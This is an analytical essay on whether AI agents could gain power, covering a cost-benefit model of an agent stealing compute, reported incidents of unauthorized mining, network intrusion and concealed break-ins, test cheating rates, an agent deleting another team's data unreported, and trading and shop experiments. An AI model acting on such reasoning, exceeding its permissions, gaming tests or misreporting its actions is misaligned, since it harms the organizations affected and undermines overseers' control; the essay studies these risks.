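The reasons against bidding for great power hardly apply to small, lawful gains. If an agent asks its user for more computing time and the user says no, the agent is no worse off. F equals S, so the threshold is zero, and even a slim chance of success makes the request worthwhile if asking takes almost no effort. A firm's AI agent that bids for a contract is in nearly the same position, because if it fails it loses only the effort of preparing the bid.

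Whether a small unlawful gain is worth pursuing depends heavily on what happens to an agent that fails. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.6 to an agent, while stealing some computing time would have a net value of 0.62 if it succeeded and 0.59 if it failed. The theft is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 1/3. If the developers would shut the agent down after a failed theft, making failure worth 0, the chance would have to be above about 0.97.

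An agent could therefore have good reason to seek many small gains but no reason to attempt a large one. Carlsmith adds that a takeover might begin with a system that isn't trying to take over and at first wants only a little more freedom, a few more resources or a better chance of survival. People often seek power gradually too.

### Do current models take openings?

Several tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what AI models do when they could break the rules and nobody has asked them to. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the clearest case of an agent acquiring resources. The agent was ROME, a language model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to do programming tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some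 looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But when they compared the alert times with their training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case it had opened an unauthorized connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Its tasks didn't include instructions to do any of this, and it didn't need to do so to complete them.

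Nobody staged these events, so they are better evidence of what an agent might do in practice than an invented scenario, but they are weaker evidence of a plan to gain power. The team was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and leads it to try many different actions, and mining may have been just one of them. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of this training, but it doesn't show that the agent had any use for the money. It also doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount mined.

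Researchers have better figures on cheating in tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by breaking into simulated computer systems. The rules limited what the models could do, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the institute's automated monitor could have missed some attempts.

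Some of the models considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. When the institute later asked models about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. In others, the model recognized the rule but did not give it enough weight to stop, so in Carlsmith's terms its inhibition was too weak.

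Although these tests were artificial, some of the models' actions affected systems outside the tests. A setup error had made one of the institute's tasks impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real people and organizations during the institute's tests.

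Companies have had similar incidents in their own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and worked together to hide it. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the working systems of real organizations.

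If models weigh consequences as Carlsmith's framework suggests, they should cheat less when they are more likely to be penalized for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested something close to this with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task under three sets of instructions, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs. The first set did not mention cheating, the second told models to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under the first set, the models appeared to complete 41.5% of the tasks on average but completed only 26.1% without cheating.

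The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The threatened penalty may explain the drop, but the strictest instructions also made the rules clearer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't vary the size of the reward or the chance of detection. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. The warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models, though some of those increases could be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

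The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 invented scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

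OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since all the models faced the same scenarios, the gap must come largely from differences between the models, such as how strongly they are motivated to follow the rules or how well they understand what the user wants. Some may also have cheated less because they recognized that they were being tested. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks that the details of training have a large influence. Both sets of results suggest that developers can prevent a good deal of misbehavior through motivation control, even when models still have the opportunity to misbehave.

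Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is a reasonable claim about a model's motives, but a model's choices also depend on what it stands to lose. The models in these tests risked very little by cheating. An agent that tried to empty a bank's accounts would have to get past the bank's security and would probably be shut down if it failed, so its willingness to delete another team's file tells us little about whether it would try. The tests are a better guide to whether a model would cheat for small gains at little risk. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same low rate in ordinary use as in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would do so about 8,000 times in a million tasks.

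## Does competition leave anything for a newcomer?

Whether a bid for power is worth making depends on its chance of success, which in a contested society depends largely on what others are doing. To win a prize that all the competitors know about, such as a government contract or a seat in parliament, a newcomer has to outdo people who are already trying to win it. There may also be gains that nobody else is pursuing, which a newcomer could win without competing.

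### A contest for a known prize

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple model of competition for a known prize in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Suppose ten firms want a government contract worth £1 million to the winner. Every firm pays for its own bid, win or lose. Its chance of winning equals its share of the bidders' total effort, so a firm that puts in a fifth of the effort has a one in five chance.

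Let V be the value of the prize, N the number of bidders, x_i the effort of bidder i, c_i the cost of each unit of that effort, and X everyone's effort added together. On average, bidder i gains

V(x_i/X) − c_i x_i

The bidder keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brought in. That happens when

V(X − x_i)/X² = c_i

If we write s_i for x_i/X, which is the bidder's chance of winning, this becomes 1 − s_i = c_i X/V. There is one such equation for each bidder. Since the chances add up to 1, adding the N equations together gives N − 1 = (X/V) × (sum of all c). Using this to eliminate X, we get

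s_i = 1 − c_i(N − 1)/(sum of all c)

The cost of the bid, c_i x_i, comes to V s_i(1 − s_i). Subtracting it from V s_i leaves an average profit of

V s_i²

If the ten firms have equal costs, each spends £90,000 on its bid and has a 10% chance of winning the £1 million contract, so its average profit is £10,000, or 1% of the prize. Together they spend £900,000 on bids. Another firm with the same costs could expect very little profit from joining them, even though the contract is valuable.

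If one of the ten is a newcomer whose costs are half those of the other nine, it wins about 53% of the time and its average profit is about 28% of the prize. Each of the others wins about 5% of the time. Even with costs only 10% lower, the newcomer would win 18% of the time and make more than three times the profit it would make with equal costs. With costs a tenth of the others', it would win about 90% of the time.

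But if all ten firms get the cheaper technology, each is back to a 10% chance and a profit of 1%. They spend as much as before but make more effort for the money. The table shows what happens as more of the ten firms halve their costs.

| Firms with half the usual costs | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's profit, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 28% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
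| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

The first rival to catch up does the newcomer little harm, because two low-cost bidders drive the other eight out of the contest. The newcomer's profit falls quickly as more rivals catch up, because it depends on an advantage that rivals don't share. An AI system that could write a better bid than any unaided person would have no edge over nine firms whose staff used equally good AI.

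A small disadvantage can also keep a newcomer out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) compares three bidders by the ratio of each one's cost to the value it places on the prize. A bidder stays out if its ratio is higher than the other two combined. Against nine equal incumbents, a newcomer that values the prize as they do will stay out if its costs are more than 12.5% above theirs. An AI agent that had to hide what it was doing, or that customers distrusted, could easily be in that position. But a bidder that values the prize twice as highly as its rivals competes as if its costs were half theirs. An agent that badly wanted power would therefore win more often than its abilities alone would suggest, provided it could pay for the effort.

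### What the model leaves out

An AI agent may well be unable to pay for the bid it needs to make. In the example, the newcomer with half the usual costs spends about £250,000 on its bid, five times as much as each incumbent. If it had only £20,000 to spend, its chance of winning would drop from 53% to about 4.5%. An agent with no money of its own therefore gains little from being efficient until somebody agrees to back it.

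The model also assumes that the last unit of effort costs no more than the first. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) analyses contests in which each further unit costs more, as it would for a firm that had already hired the best people available. Lower costs still help in these contests, but much less. Under the paper's equations, a newcomer facing nine rivals would win only 17% of the time if its costs were half of each rival's, and 41% of the time if they were a tenth. Software is probably closer to the original model, since another copy of a program costs about as much to run as the last. But further copies cost more when the owner runs short of computing power, and further effort costs more when the work needs people, land or machinery.

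Some contests are closed to outsiders. Foreign citizens usually can't stand for parliament, and in most places an AI system can't hold property in its own name or sit on a company board, however low its costs. Incumbents can also act first, for example by signing customers to ten-year contracts, and leave a newcomer nothing worth bidding for.

In the model, a newcomer might benefit if its rivals merged. If the nine incumbents combined into a single bidder, their joint profit would rise from 2.5% of the prize to 11%, and the half-cost newcomer's profit would rise from 28% to 44%, because the incumbents would no longer be driving up the effort by competing with one another. But the newcomer could be harmed if the incumbents combined to exclude it, by refusing to trade with it or lobbying for a ban.

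### Gains that nobody has taken

Competing traders can't correct every wrong price when information costs money, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). So the common argument against easy profits, that somebody would already have taken them, can't be entirely right. In their model, traders can pay for information about what a share will be worth. Those who don't pay can still learn part of it from the price, which moves when informed traders buy. If traders could learn everything from prices, nobody would have any reason to pay for information. But if nobody paid, prices would reveal nothing, and information would be well worth buying. The market settles between these extremes, where prices are wrong often enough to repay the traders who buy information. If information gets cheaper, more traders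 buy it and prices become more accurate.

Suppose reading a small company's accounts properly costs £600 of an analyst's time, and would earn £400 on average by revealing that its shares are priced too low or too high. The analyst reasonably doesn't do it. Across 10,000 such companies, that leaves £4 million unclaimed. An AI agent that could do the same reading for £5 per company would make £3.95 million.

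But a system can work badly without giving an outsider a way to exploit it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, argues in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). If you think a city's houses are too expensive, you can refuse to buy one, but it is very hard to bet that their prices will fall. Prices can therefore stay too high even if many people know it. Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was keeping money too scarce, at enormous cost to the Japanese economy. An outsider who saw the mistake couldn't correct it or collect what the country was losing, and the officials who could have corrected it had little to gain personally.

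In other cases an outsider can act because nobody else is trying. When standard light boxes did not relieve his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky filled their home with far more light bulbs, and this seemed to work. He had found no study of the idea. He could outdo the medical profession here without being a better doctor, because researchers had little incentive to test such a simple treatment.

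A very intelligent AI system would presumably notice many mistakes like the Bank of Japan's, but this would bring it no power unless it also had a seat on the bank's board or a way to bet on the outcome, or could advise somebody who did. It could do more with gains that people have left alone because collecting them is tedious. If an insurer overcharged 100,000 customers by £8 each, no customer would spend an hour on the phone to recover £8, but a company could run a copy of an agent for each of them and keep £2 from every refund. An AI system could also act fast enough to buy a batch of spare parts that a seller lists at a tenth of the right price for four minutes on a Sunday night, and it could find software flaws that nobody has had time to look for.

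Many other gains are still available because taking them is illegal. Conscience or fear of prison may stop a clerk from stealing from an employer, but neither would necessarily stop an AI agent. The agent would still have to compete with thieves, though, and they can use AI too.

Overlooked gains of every kind shrink as other people get the same tools. If many investment funds could read accounts for £5 per company, they would compete until the average find was worth about £5, leaving only £50,000 of the original £4 million to cover the cost of the reading. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once proposed testing AI systems by asking them to turn $100,000 into $1 million. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader called this naive because business people with the same AI would already have taken any such opportunity. This is a good objection once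 the tools are in general use, but firms adopt new tools at different speeds, and every improvement makes more neglected gains worth collecting. The agents that are ahead when this happens profit most.

### How much better than people could an AI be?

A newcomer can have a large advantage only if there is room to do much better than its rivals. In the AI Impacts review, Katja Grace calls this headroom, the gap between the best current performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful person never loses.

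Headroom can also be small because a task is too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten days of useful forecasts. Real weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson suggest that some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for even a superintelligent system to gain precise, lasting control over a person.

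Several readers of Heninger and Johnson replied that an agent doesn't have to predict a chaotic system to control it. An expert pinball player can't say where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it where the flippers can reach it. People likewise cope with the weather by designing buildings for a range of conditions. But another reader observed that steering a system is much harder when someone else is watching it and correcting your changes. A campaign manager can nudge voters towards a candidate, but the opposing campaign will notice and try to win them back. Competition may therefore limit an AI system's influence even where chaos doesn't.

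As AI Impacts points out, there is plenty of room to get better at competitive tasks, but the advantage disappears once rivals improve equally. A better advertisement takes customers from a rival only until the rival's advertisements improve too, just as cheaper bidding helped the newcomer only until the other nine firms could match it. A newcomer that is very good at a competitive task therefore gains power mainly before others respond.

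Grace expects more headroom above human performance in tasks where thinking time is the main limit, or where people use poor methods. We could have predicted before calculators existed that a machine would be far better at arithmetic than people, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace suspects that much human reasoning is similarly makeshift, and says that she herself uses intuitions about water to think about economies. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't find this obvious.

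### Intelligence and everything else

Grace also doubts that intelligence, even in abundance, wins contests by itself. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's power comes from the knowledge, tools and trade of a whole society. On this view, an AI system twice as clever as anyone else could afford a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good as everyone else's.

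The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of exceptional ability, worked on it. Grace adds that an American with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than a person of average intelligence. Employers and voters also care about wealth, connections and whether they can trust someone.

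These comparisons are good evidence about one clever individual but weaker evidence about software, because a company with an AI system that is a good engineer can run ten thousand copies of it. Those copies should be compared with another large organization. AI Impacts acknowledges this, saying that AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilizations. Grace also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating with one another.

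In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and few AI systems pursue goals of their own accord. That scenario now looks dated. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks and running them in large groups, like the hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. We can no longer safely assume that there will be too little AI labour to matter. Grace's point about ownership has held up better, since the profits from that labour still go to the companies.

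### Is long-term strategy different?

Even a large workforce of AI systems might not be much better than people at planning how to gain power. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that added intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They would count a bridge design as a short-term task, because engineers can test whether it will bear the load before anyone builds it, and a ten-year company plan as a long-term one, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. The longer a plan runs and the more people it involves, the more it depends on events that nobody can foresee, and beyond a certain point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

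Barak and Edelman imagine two companies that both use AI engineers and advisers, one with a human chief executive and the other with an AI. The AI executive might recommend something like a queen sacrifice in chess, which gives up a valuable piece for an advantage that appears only many moves later. The directors could not judge the plan by next year's market share or revenue, so they would have to trust the AI for years, in a world far less predictable than chess. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, or would gain much if it did.

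The evidence for this argument includes Swedish data from military entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, and mayors 0.6, although these executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to running large organizations, we would expect their leaders to score much higher.

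The data count against the idea that a modest advantage in intelligence would be enough to take control of a company. They don't show that more intelligence would be useless to an executive. Companies choose leaders for many qualities, including charm, stamina and luck, so the average leader is unlikely to be exceptional in any single one. The scores also come from a narrow range of human ability.

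A better reply is that a newcomer may not need a brilliant long-term plan. It could win one short contest after another, using the money and contacts from each to enter the next, and change course when something unexpected happened. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, marketing and software engineering. But this strategy can be very slow. An agent that started with £1 million and increased it by 20% a year would need about 52 years to overtake a rival that started with £1 billion and grew by 5% a year. It would also have to avoid being copied throughout that time.

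Their essay relied partly on the limits of AI training at the time. They noted that reinforcement learning had had very little success outside games and other simple settings, and argued that long tasks might always be difficult. If a system earns a reward only at the end of a task and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it will complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. It would then have almost no successes to learn from.

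This premise has become less plausible. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents for practical work, as ROME's developers did, and by late 2026 agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. We can't safely assume that AI systems will be unable to carry out long plans. But programmers can usually run a program to see if it works, so these successes are mostly in what Barak and Edelman would call short-term tasks. They are weak evidence of how well an AI system would run a company or a political party for ten years. The argument about unpredictable events also doesn't depend on how developers train the system.

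### Knowledge that isn't written down

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). He argues that people drew the wrong lessons about AI from chess. A chess program has complete information about the board and the rules, and it gets better with more computing power. In his view, most important work depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one subject, such as French literature, doesn't easily carry over to another, such as rocket design.

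Much of this knowledge is also private. Lee borrows the point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the information they needed was scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so Lee expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from those companies or their partners. Armies and weapons makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. The result would be a competitive economy with many AI systems rather than a single dominant one.

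In the same article, Lee suspected that AI would level off at around human performance on many tasks because it would run out of things to learn from people. A physics student who has reached the frontier with 20 textbooks won't get far beyond it by reading 200. This was wrong in at least some fields. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, though mathematics is a favourable case because a system can check a proof without building anything. A reader of Understanding AI had also pointed out that anyone who reached the frontier of every subject could probably find many new ideas by combining subjects, which few human specialists have time to do.

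Lee's stronger claim is that new knowledge about the physical world requires experiments. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament. Bostrom replied to Lee that a more intelligent designer could choose a design that was likely to work without precise measurements, much as Lego bricks click together. In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee argued that every simulation makes simplifying assumptions, and that somebody has to run physical tests to find out whether they are correct. One reader replied that engineers get a skyscraper right without first building several that fall down.

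Both sides are partly right. Engineers can skip most of the tests for a skyscraper because they have already built so many tall buildings. They know much less about technologies that nobody has tried, and those are the most likely to give a newcomer an advantage over its rivals. Better AI should reduce the number of tests, but it can't speed up the ones that depend on how long a metal part takes to wear out or a patient takes to recover.

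According to *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin no longer believes that human minds have a "special sauce" that machine learning will fail to reproduce, and she expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

### Could a superintelligent system win anyway?

In a later Understanding AI article, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee points out that a rogue AI would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. In chess, by contrast, both players begin with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power. Their ideas were useful only to governments that could enrich uranium or intercept thousands of messages.

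Even a lot of money might not solve this problem. In a discussion on Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI that wanted to build an army and had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the person in charge. Its employees would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of weapons and infrastructure and it then turned against them. He thinks they should avoid putting it in charge, but admits they may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

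The article on AI doom reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system would defeat humanity. A list of obstacles that a human journalist can think of would not reassure them. You can predict that the best chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what the guns on the Spanish ships would do. On Understanding AI, Lee replied to a similar comparison that the Europeans brought their weapons with them. If they had arrived without tools, he argued, they would have needed decades to make a gun.

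Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to develop new technology much faster than that. Understanding AI quotes their "best wild guess" that it could learn to design new forms of life within a week. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with their view that evolution's results are unpredictable however clever you are. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they treat understanding the world and acting on it as a single ability. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* instead finds this the strongest part of their case, but it assumes a system that can do anything any human has ever done and can carry out long-term plans. That assumption rules out many of the limits that the sceptics describe.

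Lee's most important argument in *Understanding AI* is that people would have AI to help them too. A person playing against a chess program can run another copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives them about an even chance of winning. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than people who take advice from the second-best. Lee expects competing laboratories to catch up with the leader within months, and thinks people will be able to give copies of the leading models different goals.

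The chess example also shows a weakness in this argument, because the person wins half the games only by letting the program make all the decisions. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone. They add that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since programs became so strong that a human partner probably added nothing. If people relied on AI advisers in the same way, their safety would depend on whether the advisers were trustworthy.

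A newcomer's chances would also depend on who had access to the best models. The leading companies have models of broadly similar ability, as Lee expected. But if a company's strongest model got out of control before its release, everyone else would have to respond with weaker models, and that model would have an advantage until they caught up. A few months might be long enough to use that advantage in a computer network, but not to build a factory.

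## How much could an AI earn or own?

Money is the easiest form of power to measure. Researchers and companies have given AI agents trading accounts, shops and freelance jobs, and the results let us test some of the arguments about competition. Financial trading is the most crowded of these lawful ways to make money, with thousands of well-funded firms looking for the same gains.

### Trading against professionals

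Some trading profits depend almost entirely on speed. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied two investments that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moves in one city first, a quick trader can buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. Together these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year. As traders got faster, slower ones found it much harder to win a share. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

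A language model takes seconds to answer, so it could not compete in these races itself. At best it could improve the programs that do, and its owner would still need the cables and a place for its machines beside the exchange, which few firms have. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) examined message records from the London Stock Exchange and found that six firms won more than 80% of the races.

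Other profits come from noticing a pattern, such as a type of share that tends to do better than the rest. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 such patterns from academic studies. Returns were 26% lower in periods the original study had not covered and 58% lower after publication, so a pattern that seemed to return 10% a year would return about 7.4% in new data and 4.2% once published. Researchers mistaking random noise for patterns could explain at most the 26% fall. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest to investors who read the studies and traded on them.

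The patterns did not disappear completely. They were most profitable among shares that were risky or hard to trade, where exploiting them costs more. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that markets leave just enough profit to pay for the work of finding it. An AI agent that has read every published study therefore starts with knowledge its rivals have been using for years.

Exceptional skill can still earn high returns. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that the Medallion fund, which trades by computer on patterns its staff keep secret, earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But its managers kept it to around $10 billion, because larger trades would have moved prices against them. If the fund had been able to reinvest everything at that rate, it would have owned most of the world's shares long ago.

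### How AI traders have done

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its second round, eight leading models each traded American technology shares in four separate contests, one of which let them see how their rivals were doing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models traded too often and made very different decisions. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

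A much larger test took place in early 2026, when users put their own cryptocurrency into accounts that AI agents managed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 of these accounts, which traded 12 "memecoins", tokens with little value beyond their popularity. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, a large cost for anyone who trades often. The agents also tended to make the same trades at the same time. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

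AI models have lost money on prediction markets, which might seem to suit them better because traders there profit by forecasting well. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so its price is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on one such exchange, Kalshi, and let them search the web and keep notes. The same models lost much less when they later traded on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available questions, though one of them made no trades.

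The table also includes a test on past prices, which Wang ran on a simulated account.

| Test | Accounts and length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, second round | 32 accounts of $10,000, two weeks | 6 made a profit; the total fell by about a third |
| Memecoins (Barton and colleagues) | 3,505 accounts funded by users, 21 days | 16.2% made a profit; the median account lost about half its value |
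| Kalshi (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 accounts of $10,000, 57 days | All lost between 16.0% and 30.8% |
| Polymarket (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 accounts, four weeks | None made a profit; the average loss was 1.1% |
| American shares (Wang) | 91 simulated runs in three periods of 10 to 12 months | No run showed significant skill |

Results were similar in sports betting. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), models bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and every leading model tested lost money on average.

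### How much of this is luck?

Almost every AI trading contest has at least one profitable model, as we would expect from chance. If each of eight models had a 30% chance of making a profit by luck, at least one would do so 94% of the time. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's count of 11 such contests. All 11 had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Early leads are just as unreliable. Halfway through the first round of Alpha Arena, DeepSeek and Qwen had each more than doubled their $10,000. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) found that a program trading the same assets at random did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. The market turned soon after the halfway point, and DeepSeek and Qwen finished with small gains while every other model lost money. When HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* compared models in live currency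 trading, Qwen came first again with a gain of 9.9%, but DeepSeek lost 15.1%.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate skill from luck. Six small and mid-size models traded shares in 56 large American companies in a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash followed by a recovery (2020). Two runs that differed only in the random aliases used to hide the companies' names ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

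Wang then worked out how much of each return came from holding shares at all, or from leaning towards a common style such as fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, measures the value of the agent's own choices. Across all the runs, alpha averaged a loss of 2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 0.1%. Wang also replaced each share the agents bought or sold with a random one from the same industry. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 would mean no skill. A simple rule that follows rising prices earned 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

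An agent could still have a useful skill that doesn't show up in a single run, because a year of share prices is so noisy. The typical uncertainty in one run's alpha was 7.2 points a year, so an agent with a real advantage of 5% a year would need about eight years of trading to prove it. Pooling the 91 runs gives a more precise estimate, and its interval allows for at most a small average advantage across these models.

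Simulations can also make an agent look much better than it is. A rule that bought after good company news and sold after bad news earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. Many headlines had come out in the evening, so the rule was trading at prices from before the news. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade. Models may also have memorized what happened in the period they are supposed to predict. Without being given any data, one model ranked individual shares by how they had moved in 2022, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements.

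These tests are mainly evidence about general-purpose models with little help. None used the strongest models of late 2026, and Wang's agents traded some of the most closely watched shares in the world. An agent inside a hedge fund would have better data and cheaper trades. Alexander Izydorczyk, an investor quoted by ThinkAdvisor, says that anyone whose AI strategy began to work would keep quiet about it.

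But a better model may not be enough. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 decisions from their second group of agents, which traded mostly with simulated money, and could not distinguish the models by the quality of their choices. The agents in that group also made basic mistakes. They typically borrowed the same amount relative to their stake whether markets were calm or volatile. About half of the trades that were up at least 3% at some point in the first day ended in a loss. Only 15% of the agents were ahead over a week, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange, though the human figure comes from a leaderboard and may overstate how well human traders do. Better software around the model could fix some of these faults, but rivals could use it too.

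### Running a business

A shop or an online service faces less direct competition than a trader, because its owner can choose a product and a group of customers that others neglect. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

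Many of the model's mistakes had little to do with rivals. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked various metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

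In a second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs and stock, and added a second AI agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. The chief executive contributed little to this, since it approved requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited the improvement more to fixed procedures, such as checking an item's cost before quoting a price. A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal did worse. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how reporters used forged board documents to persuade it to give its stock away, the kind of loss that can happen even without competitors.

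Newer models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. When Andon Labs launched the test, it estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, far more than any of these models made. Some of the profits would be hard to repeat lawfully. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

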